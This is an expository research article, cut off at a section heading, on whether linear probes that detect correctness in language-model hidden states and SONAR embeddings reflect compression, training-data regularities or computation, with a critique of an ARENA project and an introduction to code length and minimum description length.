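# Whether learned representations of correctness reflect compression efficiency or genuine reasoning

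## What it means for a model to represent correctness

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. As it processes a sentence, it turns each word into a long list of numbers and updates that list many times before it outputs anything. Simple classifiers given only these numbers can often tell a grammatical sentence from a scrambled one, a valid program from a broken one, a right sum from a wrong one, or a true statement from a false one. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, describe such a model as representing correctness. This is puzzling because a language model's basic training contains no labels for right and wrong. One explanation is that correct text takes fewer bits to encode than incorrect text, and the model picks up the difference as a by-product. Another is that the signal comes from regularities in the training data,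 such as how often a statement occurs and what text surrounds it. A third is that the model works out whether the text is correct.

### Hidden states and embeddings

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. The *hidden state* is the list of numbers that the model holds at one layer for one token. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) examined a small open model with 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state, so a ten-token sentence yields 360 hidden states. Each layer can combine information about a token with information from the tokens before it. The hidden state at the final token can therefore reflect the whole sentence, and researchers often look there. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues,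 2026), for example, used the hidden state at the final token, which was generally a punctuation mark.

The model learns by next-token prediction. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the actual next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually appear in a sentence gives its *string probability*. A sentence with many unlikely tokens has a low string probability, whether those tokens come from errors, rare names or unusual ideas.

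An *autoencoder* is trained to reconstruct its input. One half compresses the input into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other half rebuilds the input from it. SONAR, a text autoencoder from Meta, does this with whole sentences, and its embeddings carry a correctness signal of very uneven strength. Because an embedding has a fixed size and must hold everything needed to rebuild the input, training directly pushes an autoencoder to save space. A next-token predictor reduces code length by giving high probability to the token that comes next, and its hidden states need not be compact.

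### How a probe works

A *linear probe* predicts a property from a model's hidden states or embeddings using one weighted sum. To probe for correctness, researchers collect hidden states for items labelled correct or incorrect, fit a weight for each number in the hidden state, and test the weights on items not used to fit them. The *correctness signal* is whatever lets the probe succeed.

There are two common ways to find the weights. Wang and colleagues used logistic regression, which computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ the weights, $b$ a constant and $\sigma$ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities for the labelled examples are close to their labels. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, instead compute the weights directly as $\theta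 = \mu^1 - \mu^0$, where $\mu^1$ is the mean hidden state of the grammatical sentences and $\mu^0$ that of the ungrammatical ones.

Real probes work with thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose the hidden states of correct sentences average (3, 1) and those of incorrect sentences average (1, 2). The difference between the means is (2, −1), and the point halfway between them is (2, 1.5). A new sentence has the hidden state (2.5, 1). Subtracting the halfway point leaves (0.5, −0.5), and weighting these numbers by the difference between the means gives a score of 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 1.5. The score is positive, so the probe labels the sentence correct. Another sentence, at (1.5, 2.5), becomes (−0.5, 1) and scores 2 × (−0.5) + (−1) × 1 = −2, so the probe labels it incorrect.

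A common measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a random correct item scores above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require choosing a cutoff between correct and incorrect.

### Finding information is not the same as finding its use

Researchers fit the probe after the model has finished training, and the model never interacts with it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) therefore treats a successful probe as evidence that hidden states correlate with a property, which leaves open whether the model uses that property to make predictions. The review includes experiments in which probes could learn to detect a property even though it was constant in the networks' training data, so tracking it could not have helped the networks.

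Newer experiments measure the gap between what probes can decode and what a model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split the hidden states of a nine-billion-parameter model into thousands of simpler components and deleted some of them while the model judged factual statements. Deleting components that mattered to both a truth probe and the model's own output flipped up to 27% of the answers. Deleting the same number of components that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. Probes read the count poorly from middle-layer states that influenced it, and read it well from final-layer states that no longer influenced it.

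Two probes of similar accuracy can find directions that differ in how much they affect a model's output. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained class-means and logistic-regression probes on statements about which country a city is in. Both kinds of probe also classified statements about Spanish words about equally well. They then shifted a model's hidden states along each probe's direction while the model labeled false Spanish statements as true or false. On a scale where 0 means the shift had no effect and 1 means the model labeled false statements "true" as confidently as it did true ones, the class-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13.

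A model's hidden states can also contain information that doesn't affect any of its answers. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a small model 1,200 candidate conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered YES every time because of a constant bias toward that word, but a probe on its hidden states separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUC of 0.96.

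A probe may also detect something other than what its label suggests. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes probes that perfectly distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive problems. The three types came from different datasets with different formats, and once the researchers removed the effect of format, accuracy fell to chance. A probe's failure doesn't show that the information is absent either, since a linear probe can detect only what a weighted sum of activations captures. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe predicted the success of one model, set to reason at length, with an AUC of 0.64, while a small neural network using the same activations reached 0.76.

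### Four things called correctness

Studies of correctness signals use "correctness" to mean at least four properties, and a result about one may be weak evidence about the others.

Text is well-formed if it follows the rules of its language, such as English grammar or Python syntax, which is different from being likely. Wang and colleagues give the example "The key to the cabinets are on the table", which is ungrammatical because the verb should agree with "key". People often make this mistake, so the sentence is almost certainly more likely to occur than a grammatical one about a key too rusted to fit its keyhole. A grammar probe that only separated common sentences from rare ones would get this pair wrong.

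Factual truth depends on how the world is. "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is well formed but false. Marks and Tegmark apply the term only to declarative statements of this kind, which excludes answers to questions and compliance with instructions. Compliance is different from truth because a model that is told to answer incorrectly can comply by writing something false.

A model has to work out other results from the text at hand, such as a sum, the position of a chess piece after twenty moves, or the validity of an argument. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises. For example, "robins can swim" follows from "all birds can swim" and "robins are birds", even though it seems implausible on its own. A model may have stored the fact that Denver is in the United States, but it can't have stored whether an argument is valid if that argument wasn't in its training data.

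Finally, a model may represent whether its own answer will be right before it has produced one. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a model would answer correctly from its hidden states at the last token of the question. Di Cicco did the same for 444 programming tasks and reached an AUC of 0.881. Part of that came from the length of the task description, which alone gave 0.657, but the probe still scored 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length. Such a signal may well reflect how hard or familiar the question is more than anything about a solution. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that a direction learned on trivia questions predicted success on questions about cities and birth years, but was close to chance on mathematical word problems.

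These meanings are easy to confuse in code. A Python function with a missing bracket has a syntax error. One that divides by zero is syntactically valid but crashes when it runs, and one that sorts a list in the wrong order runs without an error but fails its tests. A probe that separates correct from incorrect code could be detecting any of these kinds of error, depending on how the researchers broke their programs.

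### Why the signal was learned, and what it tracks now

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) distinguish two questions about the directions that separate true from false statements: why they arise during training, and how the model computes them when it processes a new text. People often confuse these questions. The claim that the signal comes from compression may be about how the model was trained, and the claim that it comes from reasoning may be about how the model works now, in which case the two claims are compatible.

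Suppose a probe separates correct sums from incorrect ones. The model may have acquired this signal because most sums in its training text were correct, but we would still not know what the signal responds to. It might respond to whether the model has seen the whole line before. If it responds to the last digit, it would reject 345 + 234 = 580 but accept 345 + 234 = 679. If it responds to the total, 579, it would reject both. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a *foil*, an incorrect item designed to closely resemble a correct one. Here 679 is a better foil than 580 because its last digit is correct.

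Researchers can study why a correctness signal arises by training models from scratch on text they control, changing one feature of that text, and training again. To learn what the signal tracks in a trained model, they need comparison examples that remove one cue after another, and they need to intervene on the hidden states.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

The compression explanation starts from the fact that a model needs fewer bits to encode a string when it assigns that string a higher probability. Correct text follows rules, which make it predictable, so a model trained to save bits would come to treat it differently from noise. But false text can also be regular. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, separates random errors, which can't be predicted from the problem, from coherent errors, which come from one false rule applied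 throughout. If a training corpus had 5,000 problems, each with its own random wrong answer, a model could reproduce those answers only by memorising them all. If the wrong answers all came from the same false rule, the model would need only that rule, which might be no longer than the true one. The explanation's distinctive prediction is that the correctness signal grows with the saving in code length and does not mark coherent errors as incorrect. Krestnikov keeps this reasoning only as motivation, because the experiments designed to isolate compression as the mechanism turned out to measure something else.

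On the data-regularities explanation, the model has learned which statements are common and which appear together. In an example from Ravfogel and colleagues, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to call the earth flat as well. A model therefore predicts the rest of the page better if it represents what kind of page it is. If this explanation is right, the signal should follow frequency and co-occurrence. It should mark a falsehood as correct where the falsehood is more common than the truth, and a change in the surrounding text should be able to change it. Tests on simple, uncontroversial facts can't show whether the signal follows truth or frequency, since such facts are also widely repeated. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements do not separate truth from what people commonly believe.

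If the model instead computes whether the text is correct, the signal should persist when the candidate text alone doesn't reveal the answer, and it should fail when the calculation is beyond the model. Villuri and colleagues built a task that meets the first condition. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes a series of moves, and a candidate statement gives its final position. Each false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of steps, so false and true candidates contain the same coordinates overall. A probe that saw only the candidate scored 0.500. A probe on the model's hidden states scored 0.70 on short paths and 0.58 on paths too long for the model to track silently. A score of 0.70 is modest, but the score was lower when the calculation was harder, and neither the frequency nor the look of the coordinates can account for that.

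The three explanations can all be true of the same signal. Most three-digit sums in ordinary text are right, and using this regularity shortens the code needed to record the text. Someone with no idea which of the 1,799 possible totals is coming needs almost eleven bits to record it, while someone who can add needs almost none. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so memorising their totals would take a lot of storage, and addition may be the most compact way to predict them. In that case, the regularity came from the data, the pressure to shorten the code favoured using it, and the signal now depends on a calculation. The same pressure could have led the model to learn a false rule if the text had followed one.

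Ravfogel and colleagues built a very small model whose training text puts true statements next to other true statements. Keeping track of truth lowers the model's prediction error on later tokens. The model does this by comparing what it has memorised about a subject with what the text asserts. The same signal can therefore help compression and come from a comparison, so the disagreement is over what the signal tracks. On that question, the compression and reasoning explanations make different predictions about particular foils.

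### A working definition of reasoning

AI systems can reason, since they now help produce computer-checked proofs of famous conjectures. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that Levent Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it as correct. It remains uncertain whether a given correctness signal in a given model comes from reasoning.

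For that purpose, a signal can be said to reflect reasoning if it depends on an intermediate computation on the particular input. This definition does not require consciousness, understanding or written-out steps. To test for reasoning, a researcher can change one of the ant's moves and leave the candidate position alone. If this changes the right verdict, the signal should change too. If the model's hidden states encode the ant's position after the second move, altering that encoded position should also alter the verdict. A model that only recognises "7 × 8 = 56" as a familiar string is not reasoning in this sense. Recalling a fact and comparing it with the text, as Ravfogel and colleagues' small model does, is a borderline case because the comparison is a computation on the input, but a very short one.

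The layer at which correctness becomes readable is partial evidence of how a model computes it. When Villuri and colleagues probed their small model on logical conclusions, AUC stayed between 0.50 and 0.60 through the fourth layer and levelled off at about 0.95 by the sixteenth. A baseline that measured only word overlap reached 0.76. The model evidently did a good deal of processing before correctness became readable, which is consistent with intermediate computation, but the curve does not identify the steps.

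## A text autoencoder tested on grammar, code, arithmetic and chess

An autoencoder is well suited to testing the compression explanation because its embeddings have a fixed size. In the last week of ARENA 5.0, a training programme in AI safety research, two participants spent about four days each probing SONAR, Meta's text autoencoder. One of them tested whether its embeddings separate correct from incorrect text in grammar, Python code, arithmetic and chess. The separation was strong for code and grammar, weaker for addition and almost absent for chess. The participant concluded that the correctness signal comes from efficient compression, not explicit reasoning. Whether the results support that conclusion depends on how SONAR learned its embeddings and on what else differed between the correct and incorrect examples.

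### How SONAR turns a sentence into one vector

*SONAR* (Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot, 2023) starts from an existing translation model, NLLB 1B, and changes what its encoder passes to its decoder. The 24-layer encoder produces a list of 1,024 numbers for each input token. SONAR averages these lists number by number, a step called mean pooling, so a sentence of any length becomes a single list of 1,024 numbers. The average can still carry information about word order, because each encoder output depends on the token's position and neighbours. Averaging plain word vectors would lose that information and give "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same result.

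SONAR's decoder also has 24 layers and writes text one token at a time. It has access only to the embedding, a marker for the output language and the tokens it has written so far, whereas the decoder in an ordinary translation model also has access to every input token. Changing the language marker allows the same embedding to be decoded into English or Swahili.

Training minimises a sum of three terms:

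$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MT}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAE}}$$

The translation term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MT}}$, falls when the decoder gives a higher probability to the correct translation of the input. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}}$ is the squared distance between the embeddings of a sentence and its translation, so training pulls these embeddings together. For the denoising term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAE}}$, the encoder receives a corrupted sentence and the decoder has to produce the clean one.

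Reproducing the input is thus a small part of SONAR's training, even though people call it an autoencoder. Duquenne and colleagues kept it small because plain autoencoding, in which the decoder copies an uncorrupted input, made the embeddings of different languages drift apart. They scored reconstructions with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences two texts share, and averaged the scores over 200 languages. A version trained only to translate scored 28.6. Adding plain autoencoding raised the score to 94.6, but it also raised the share of sentences whose closest match in the other language was not their translation from 1.3% to 15.9%. The final recipe kept that error at 1.4% and scored 32.4 on reconstruction, or 41.7 after extra training for the decoder.

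English scores are much higher than this average. *Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024) reports 70.5 to 79.5 on four collections of English text. BLEU also penalises harmless paraphrase. In an example from Duquenne and colleagues, SONAR rebuilt a long sentence about a diabetes researcher and kept every name, but wrote "warned" for "cautioned" and "early stages" for "early days".

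The score of 94.6 poses a problem for the compression explanation because it means 1,024 numbers can hold nearly all of a typical sentence. Duquenne and colleagues conclude that the fixed size is not a hard limitation. If the representation has spare capacity, the pressure to compress may be weaker than the word "bottleneck" suggests, at least for short sentences.

### The tests and their results

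For grammar, code, sums and the legality of chess games, the participant embedded correct and incorrect examples and fitted a logistic regression probe. The participant also used probes to look for features of the chess position, and plotted the embeddings using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the points vary most without using labels.

| Test | Correct examples | Incorrect examples | Result |
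|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Grammatical sentences | The same sentences with the words jumbled | 93% on test items, 94% in training |
| Code | Python functions that run | Similarly named functions with syntax or runtime errors | 96% on test items, 98% in training |
| Addition | "The result of X + Y is Z", with the right Z | The same sentence with a random Z | 76% on test items, 80% in training |
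| Subtraction, multiplication | As for addition | As for addition | Below chance |
| Chess legality | Randomly generated legal games | Games with illegal moves inserted | Weak, better with more illegal moves |
| Chess position | Not applicable: the probe predicted features of the board | Not applicable | No better than the most common answer |

The first grammar test compared sentences with random text. The two separated clearly in the PCA plot, but random text differs from ungrammatical text in many ways, so the participant switched to jumbled sentences, which keep the same vocabulary. The jumbled and original sentences didn't separate in the plot, though the probe still distinguished them. Word order evidently changes the embedding less than other features, such as topic, do. The weights learned on English also classified sentences in other languages, which the participant took as a sign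 that SONAR represents grammar independently of language.

The chess test was meant to rule out memorisation. Hardly any randomly generated game would appear in SONAR's training text, so an encoder could recognise an illegal move only by applying the rules to the earlier moves. To do that reliably, it would have to track the pieces. The participant therefore probed for features of the board, such as whether White still had a queen and which side had more material. The baseline was to always give the most common answer. For example, if White still had a queen in 70% of the games, always answering "yes" would score 70%. The probes did no better than this baseline, although some networks trained on chess games do track the board.

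### Compression and frequency predict the same ranking

After the code result, the participant proposed the *Decoder Efficiency Hypothesis*. Valid code follows consistent rules, so a decoder that has learned the rules needs less information to rebuild it. Recording validity in the embedding would narrow down what the decoder has to write, so training would favor an encoder that does this. The write-up also offers another explanation, that the signal depends on how common each kind of text is in the training data. Code and ordinary language are common, arithmetic is less so, and chess notation is rare.

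These explanations are hard to tell apart because a trained model finds short codes for patterns that were common in its training data. Separating them would require text that is regular but rare, or common but irregular, which the four domains don't provide. Grammatical sentences are common and regular, while random chess games are rare and hard to predict, so both explanations predict that grammar ranks above chess.

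The frequency explanation also depends on SONAR having seen a lot of code in training, which is doubtful. Barrault and colleagues report that SONAR was trained on translation pairs of rather short sentences. It reconstructs code, links and numbers surprisingly well, but small changes to the embedding easily ruin such text, which they attribute to a mismatch with the training data. Some code may well have been in the pairs collected from the web. Still, the strongest signal in the project came from code, which SONAR probably saw little of. Either frequency is not what matters, or the code probe was detecting something simpler than validity.

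A newer model could partly test whether frequency drives the signal. Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual SONAR*, deliberately included code and mathematics, pairing snippets from seven programming languages and formulas from scientific papers with descriptions in ordinary language. If frequency drives the signal, the same probes should do better on this model's embeddings, especially for mathematics. But either of two other differences could also strengthen a correctness signal. The new model starts from a Llama language model, which had its own training, and it learns to separate a sentence's embedding from those of near-copies with one altered detail, such as a number.

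The Decoder Efficiency Hypothesis also has a gap, because valid text could be easier to rebuild even if the encoder stores nothing about validity. Two different texts usually have different embeddings, and a probe needs only a consistent difference. The decoder may not use that difference. In the other participant's experiments, the embeddings of about 300 English sentences and their Spanish translations separated along a clear direction, but shifting an English embedding along it to the Spanish side had no effect on the decoded text. The equivalent test for grammar would be to shift the embedding of a jumbled sentence along the probe's direction and see whether the decoder puts the words back in order.

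### What else differed between the examples

The code test has the highest score and perhaps the weakest design. The working functions did things like printing a string or adding an entry to a dictionary, and many of the broken ones divided by zero. A probe could classify most of them correctly by detecting a division sign or the word "print". The clean separation in the PCA plot also suggests this kind of surface difference, because PCA picks up the largest differences in a set of texts, and functions written from different templates differ a great deal. A better test would use the same characters in both versions, such as a function that returns 0 / 10, which runs, and one that returns 10 / 0, which crashes.

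For addition, a probe may be able to separate right from wrong answers by their size. Suppose X, Y and the wrong answers all lie between 1 and 99. Just over half of the true sums then have three digits, and none of the wrong answers do. A probe that labels every three-digit answer correct and everything else incorrect would get about 75% right without doing any addition, close to the 76% in the project. It would also label about half the true sums incorrect, and the project's plot does show the true sums in two groups, one of them on the incorrect side.

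These ranges are an assumption, and the multiplication result is evidence against them. Most products of two such numbers have at least three digits, so the same shortcut should have made multiplication easy unless the wrong products came from a wider range. A safer wrong answer to test is a near miss such as 12 + 35 = 49, which matches the correct equation in size, number of digits and wording.

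The below-chance accuracy may be noise if the score was only slightly under 50%. A larger shortfall can come from how the examples were split between training and test sets. For example, "14 × 6 is 84" might be in the training set and "14 × 6 is 31" in the test set. A probe that has only learned to associate 14 × 6 with the label "correct" will get the test example wrong, and if most problems are split like this, it will score below 50%. Putting both versions of a problem in the same set prevents this.

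Length is another possible cue, and SONAR encodes it strongly. *The Semantic Bottleneck* (Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) compared three kinds of embedding and found that length was most prominent in SONAR's, where its correlation with the leading principal components was 0.819, against 0.432 for the least affected kind. Length matters little for the grammar test, because a jumbled sentence has as many words as the original. It matters more for code, where a broken function may be systematically shorter or longer than a working one, and for sums, where a longer answer can take more tokens.

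Averaging word vectors does not remove information about sentence length either. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016) reports that a classifier could predict a sentence's length from its averaged word vectors with 45% to 65% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Although an average does not explicitly record the number of words, averages over more words tend to lie closer to the overall mean, and a probe can use that.

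The chess result could arise without any knowledge of the rules. Suppose each illegal move has a one in ten chance of looking odd, for instance because it is a rare string in chess notation. A game with one illegal move would then have a 10% chance of containing an odd-looking one, and a game with ten would have a 65% chance. Accuracy would therefore rise with the number of illegal moves even if the encoder did not track where the pieces stood.

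The failure to recover the board position is just as hard to interpret. A game of 25 moves by each side takes roughly 250 characters, and Barrault and colleagues found that SONAR has trouble with longer texts. The embedding may have lost some of the moves, in which case no probe could recover the position. Decoding the embedding and comparing the result with the original moves would show whether this happened.

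Jumbled sentences are the best incorrect examples in the project because a probe can't identify them by which words are present. They are still crude, since shuffling puts words next to each other that almost never occur together. If capital letters and full stops move with the words, a full stop in mid-sentence also reveals the shuffling. A sentence with a single agreement error, like the one about the key to the cabinets, would be a much harder test.

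### How the training objectives could produce the signal

SONAR's denoising term complicates the claim that correctness emerges without any training for it. The encoder receives damaged text and the decoder must write the undamaged version, so the model is trained directly to handle errors. This training could raise or lower the probe's accuracy. The signal would disappear if the encoder learned to give damaged and clean text the same embedding, but it would grow if the encoder learned to mark damage for the decoder to repair, in which case compression would explain little of the growth.

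Duquenne and colleagues took SONAR's denoising task from Liu and colleagues (2020), who blanked out stretches of words and changed the order of whole sentences. If SONAR's noise was the same, the model was never trained to unscramble the words within a sentence, so the grammar result can't come directly from such training. Duquenne and colleagues also trained versions without the denoising term, and probing one of those would show whether the signal depends on it.

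The translation and squared-error terms could explain why the grammar probe works across languages. Both encourage the encoder to put a sentence and its translation in nearly the same place, so a probe fitted in English has a good chance of working in Spanish, whatever it detects. A topic probe would probably transfer too. The transfer is therefore weak evidence for a universal representation of grammar. It does show that jumbling sentences moves their embeddings in a similar direction in several languages, even though training aligns well-formed sentences and includes few jumbled ones. Testing the version of SONAR with plain autoencoding, where the embeddings of different languages had drifted apart, would help show whether this similarity depends on alignment.

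Translation, the largest term in the training objective, may also explain the signal in another way. It trains the decoder to write well-formed text in the target language, and the source sentences are mostly well formed too. This doesn't require the encoder to preserve the exact order of a jumbled sentence. The encoder may give such a sentence an unusual embedding because it has rarely processed anything like it. A probe could then separate familiar from unfamiliar input even if SONAR had not learned a feature for grammar.

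### Controls that would narrow the explanations

One standard control measures how much the probe itself can learn. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict it. Knowledge of language doesn't help with this task, so success shows only that the probe can memorise. They define *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. When selectivity is low, high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about what the representation encodes.

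The control needs some adjustment for whole sentences, because if every sentence has its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new sentences, and test accuracy will be about 50% however powerful the probe is. The random labels have to be assigned to something that recurs, such as the first number in a sum or the template of a function. In the SONAR project, training and test accuracy differ by only one to four percentage points on the tasks that worked, so pure memorisation is not the main worry, but a probe that generalises well may still have learned a shortcut.

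An untrained encoder with SONAR's architecture but random weights addresses that worry better, because anything a probe reads from its embeddings comes from the input text and the architecture. If the code probe scored 90% on an untrained encoder, most of the 96% could be achieved without anything SONAR learned. Averaged word vectors are an even simpler baseline. A probe on them would score exactly 50% on jumbled sentences, since jumbling keeps the same words, but it could do very well on functions that contain different words.

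The most useful comparison for testing the compression explanation may be with NLLB 1B, the translation model SONAR was developed from. Its decoder could attend to every token, so its encoder did not have to compress a sentence into one vector. Duquenne and colleagues averaged the encoder's outputs and found that translations already lay close together, with an error of 3.7%. If the same averages also separated grammatical from jumbled sentences with 93% accuracy, the fixed-size embedding could not be the source of the signal.

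*Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) tests how well embeddings predict the number of propositions in a sentence, which grows with the number of words. A token count alone had a correlation of 0.810 with the right answer and beat two of the three probes, so the raw correlations could not show whether the probes had detected anything beyond length. Controlling for length showed that they had. With length held constant, the probes kept correlations of 0.40 to 0.49. On pairs of sentences with exactly the same length, they picked the one with more propositions 67% to 71% of the time, while an established rule-based counter fell below chance.

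The chess failures are a reason to try a non-linear probe, such as a small neural network, because the linear one may have missed the board position. A more flexible probe can also learn more of the task by itself, which makes the control tasks and the untrained encoder more important.

### Whether correct text is easier to reconstruct

The Decoder Efficiency Hypothesis is about reconstruction, but the project never measured reconstruction error. A simple way to measure it would be to encode matched correct and incorrect texts, decode them, and compare how much of each is recovered.

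Shardlow (2025), in *Text Simplification with Sentence Embeddings*, measured how well SONAR's reconstructions kept the meaning of complex sentences and simplified versions of them. On one dataset, the reconstructions scored 0.923 for the complex sentences and 0.924 for the simple ones. On another, they scored 0.824 and 0.855. So simpler text had at most a small advantage. All of these sentences were grammatical, so the results don't show how well SONAR reconstructs jumbled ones.

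The other ARENA participant found that SONAR can rebuild some ungrammatical text. It perfectly reconstructed sequences made of one word and a row of identical filler symbols, with errors only above about 30 tokens. These sequences are very regular, which fits the idea that regularity matters more than correctness. Another experiment altered an embedding so that the verb in a short sentence should have decoded as "apple", but the decoder produced "likes". The decoder seems to favour a grammatical continuation over what the embedding specifies, as the hypothesis requires. Duquenne and colleagues warn for this reason that some of a reconstruction's content may come from the decoder rather than the embedding.

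Barrault and colleagues measured something close to ease of decoding on a much larger scale. They added random noise to the embeddings of 50 million pieces of text, decoded the results, and called a text fragile if its meaning was easily lost. The most fragile 5% were mostly links, references, identification codes, numbers and mixtures of languages. Short technical phrases could also be more fragile than everyday phrases of similar length. Familiar and predictable text is evidently more robust, but the study compared different kinds of text, so it does not show whether a correct version of a text is more robust than an incorrect one.

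Allesiardo, Caubrière and Vielzeuf (2026), in *Forewarned is Forearmed*, found that certain numbers in SONAR's embeddings are sensitive to disturbances and can indicate faulty decoding. If the grammar and code probes rely on those numbers, that would be decent evidence for the Decoder Efficiency Hypothesis, because the probes would be detecting text that is hard to decode.

Other autoencoders do show a large difference between natural and random text. In *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model* (2024), Ge and colleagues compressed passages of 512 tokens into 128 vectors and had a language model restore them. The model restored ordinary text almost perfectly, with a BLEU score of 99.3, while random tokens scored 0.2. When they replaced every token in a text with the next one in the model's vocabulary list, the score was 3.5. The altered text contains hardly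 more information than the original, because anyone who knows the rule can undo it.

The project's write-up relates compressibility to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a text. By that standard, the shifted text is almost as simple as the original, yet the autoencoder could barely restore it. How easily the model could reconstruct a text depended on the regularities it had learned, which makes the compression explanation much more similar to the one based on training data.

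In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), Kuratov and colleagues searched for a single input vector that would make an unchanged language model reproduce a given text. With an eight-billion-parameter model, this worked for passages of up to 1,568 tokens, but for only about half as many tokens of randomly chosen words. The limit depended less on a text's length than on how unpredictable it was to the model. This supports the central idea of the Decoder Efficiency Hypothesis, that a vector has to supply only what the decoder can't predict.

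A wrong sum, though, is much closer to correct text than random words are. "The result of 12 + 35 is 49" is fluent and differs from the correct version by one digit. The correct version is easier to reconstruct only if the decoder can compute 47 from the rest of the sentence, or has seen the sum often enough to predict it. The noise experiment of Barrault and colleagues could test this by adding noise to the embeddings of right and near-miss sums, decoding them, and counting how often wrong sums become right and right sums become wrong. If wrong sums become right more often than the reverse, and the sums are too rare to have been memorised, then the decoder's preference for correct text includes some arithmetic.

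## Why correct text can be shorter to encode, and when it is not

The compression explanation depends on correct text taking fewer bits to encode than incorrect text, and on a model saving bits by recording which kind of text it has. Both savings can be calculated for simple cases, and the first does not guarantee the second.

### Code length and probability

Imagine a sender and a receiver who agree on a string of bits, called a codeword, for every possible message. No codeword may be the start of another, so that the receiver can tell where each one ends. This makes short codewords scarce. If "0" is a codeword, no other codeword can start with 0, which rules out half of the possibilities. A three-bit codeword uses up an eighth of them, and a codeword of $\ell$ bits uses up $2^{-\ell}$. These shares can add up to at most 1, and the average message is shortest when each message's share equals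 its probability $p$. Setting $2^{-\ell} = p$ gives the code length:

$$\ell = -\log_2 p$$

A message with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1,000 takes about 10.

A language model computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Code length in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of probability, so *Information Capacity* (2025) computes a text's code length by adding up the code lengths of its tokens. For example, three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 take 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. Standard coding methods can use the model's probabilities to compress the text into a file of almost exactly the computed length.

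Now suppose that texts $x$ occur with probability $q(x)$ while the model assigns them $p(x)$. The average code length is the *cross-entropy*:

$$H(q,p) = -\sum_x q(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

The expected code length is lowest when the model's distribution $q$ equals the text's true distribution $p$, and any mismatch adds bits. Next-token training minimises this same quantity, so *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) treats learning to predict text and learning to compress it as equivalent. Saying that a model gives the correct answer a higher probability is therefore the same as saying that it encodes that answer in fewer bits, so neither statement explains the other.

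### Counting the bits for the rule

So far the receiver has had the model for free. That makes compression too easy, because a "model" that simply lists the whole corpus would need almost no further bits to reproduce it. The principle of *minimum description length* (MDL) closes this loophole by counting two parts:

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

$L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to state a rule or model $H$, and $L(D \mid H)$ is the number needed to record the data $D$ once the receiver has $H$. The best explanation of the data minimizes $L(H) + L(D \mid H)$. Short rules are scarce for the same reason as short codewords. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that at most $2^k$ predictors can have a description of $k$ bits or fewer. A short rule that fits a lot of data is therefore unlikely to fit by coincidence.

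A million repetitions of "01" have low *Kolmogorov complexity* because the shortest program that prints them is about one line long. A million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the flips. A counting argument in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) implies that fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by ten bits or more. The choice of programming language changes any string's complexity by at most a fixed amount. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for all strings, so researchers estimate it with practical compressors.

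Language models compress data well if their own size isn't counted. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) found that they beat all the other compressors it tested, even on images and audio, but did badly on one gigabyte of data once their parameters were included in the compressed size. At two bytes per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes, which is already far more than the original data. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* points out that the model's size becomes negligible when it is used to compress enough text.

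### The cost of a wrong sum and of a jumbled sentence

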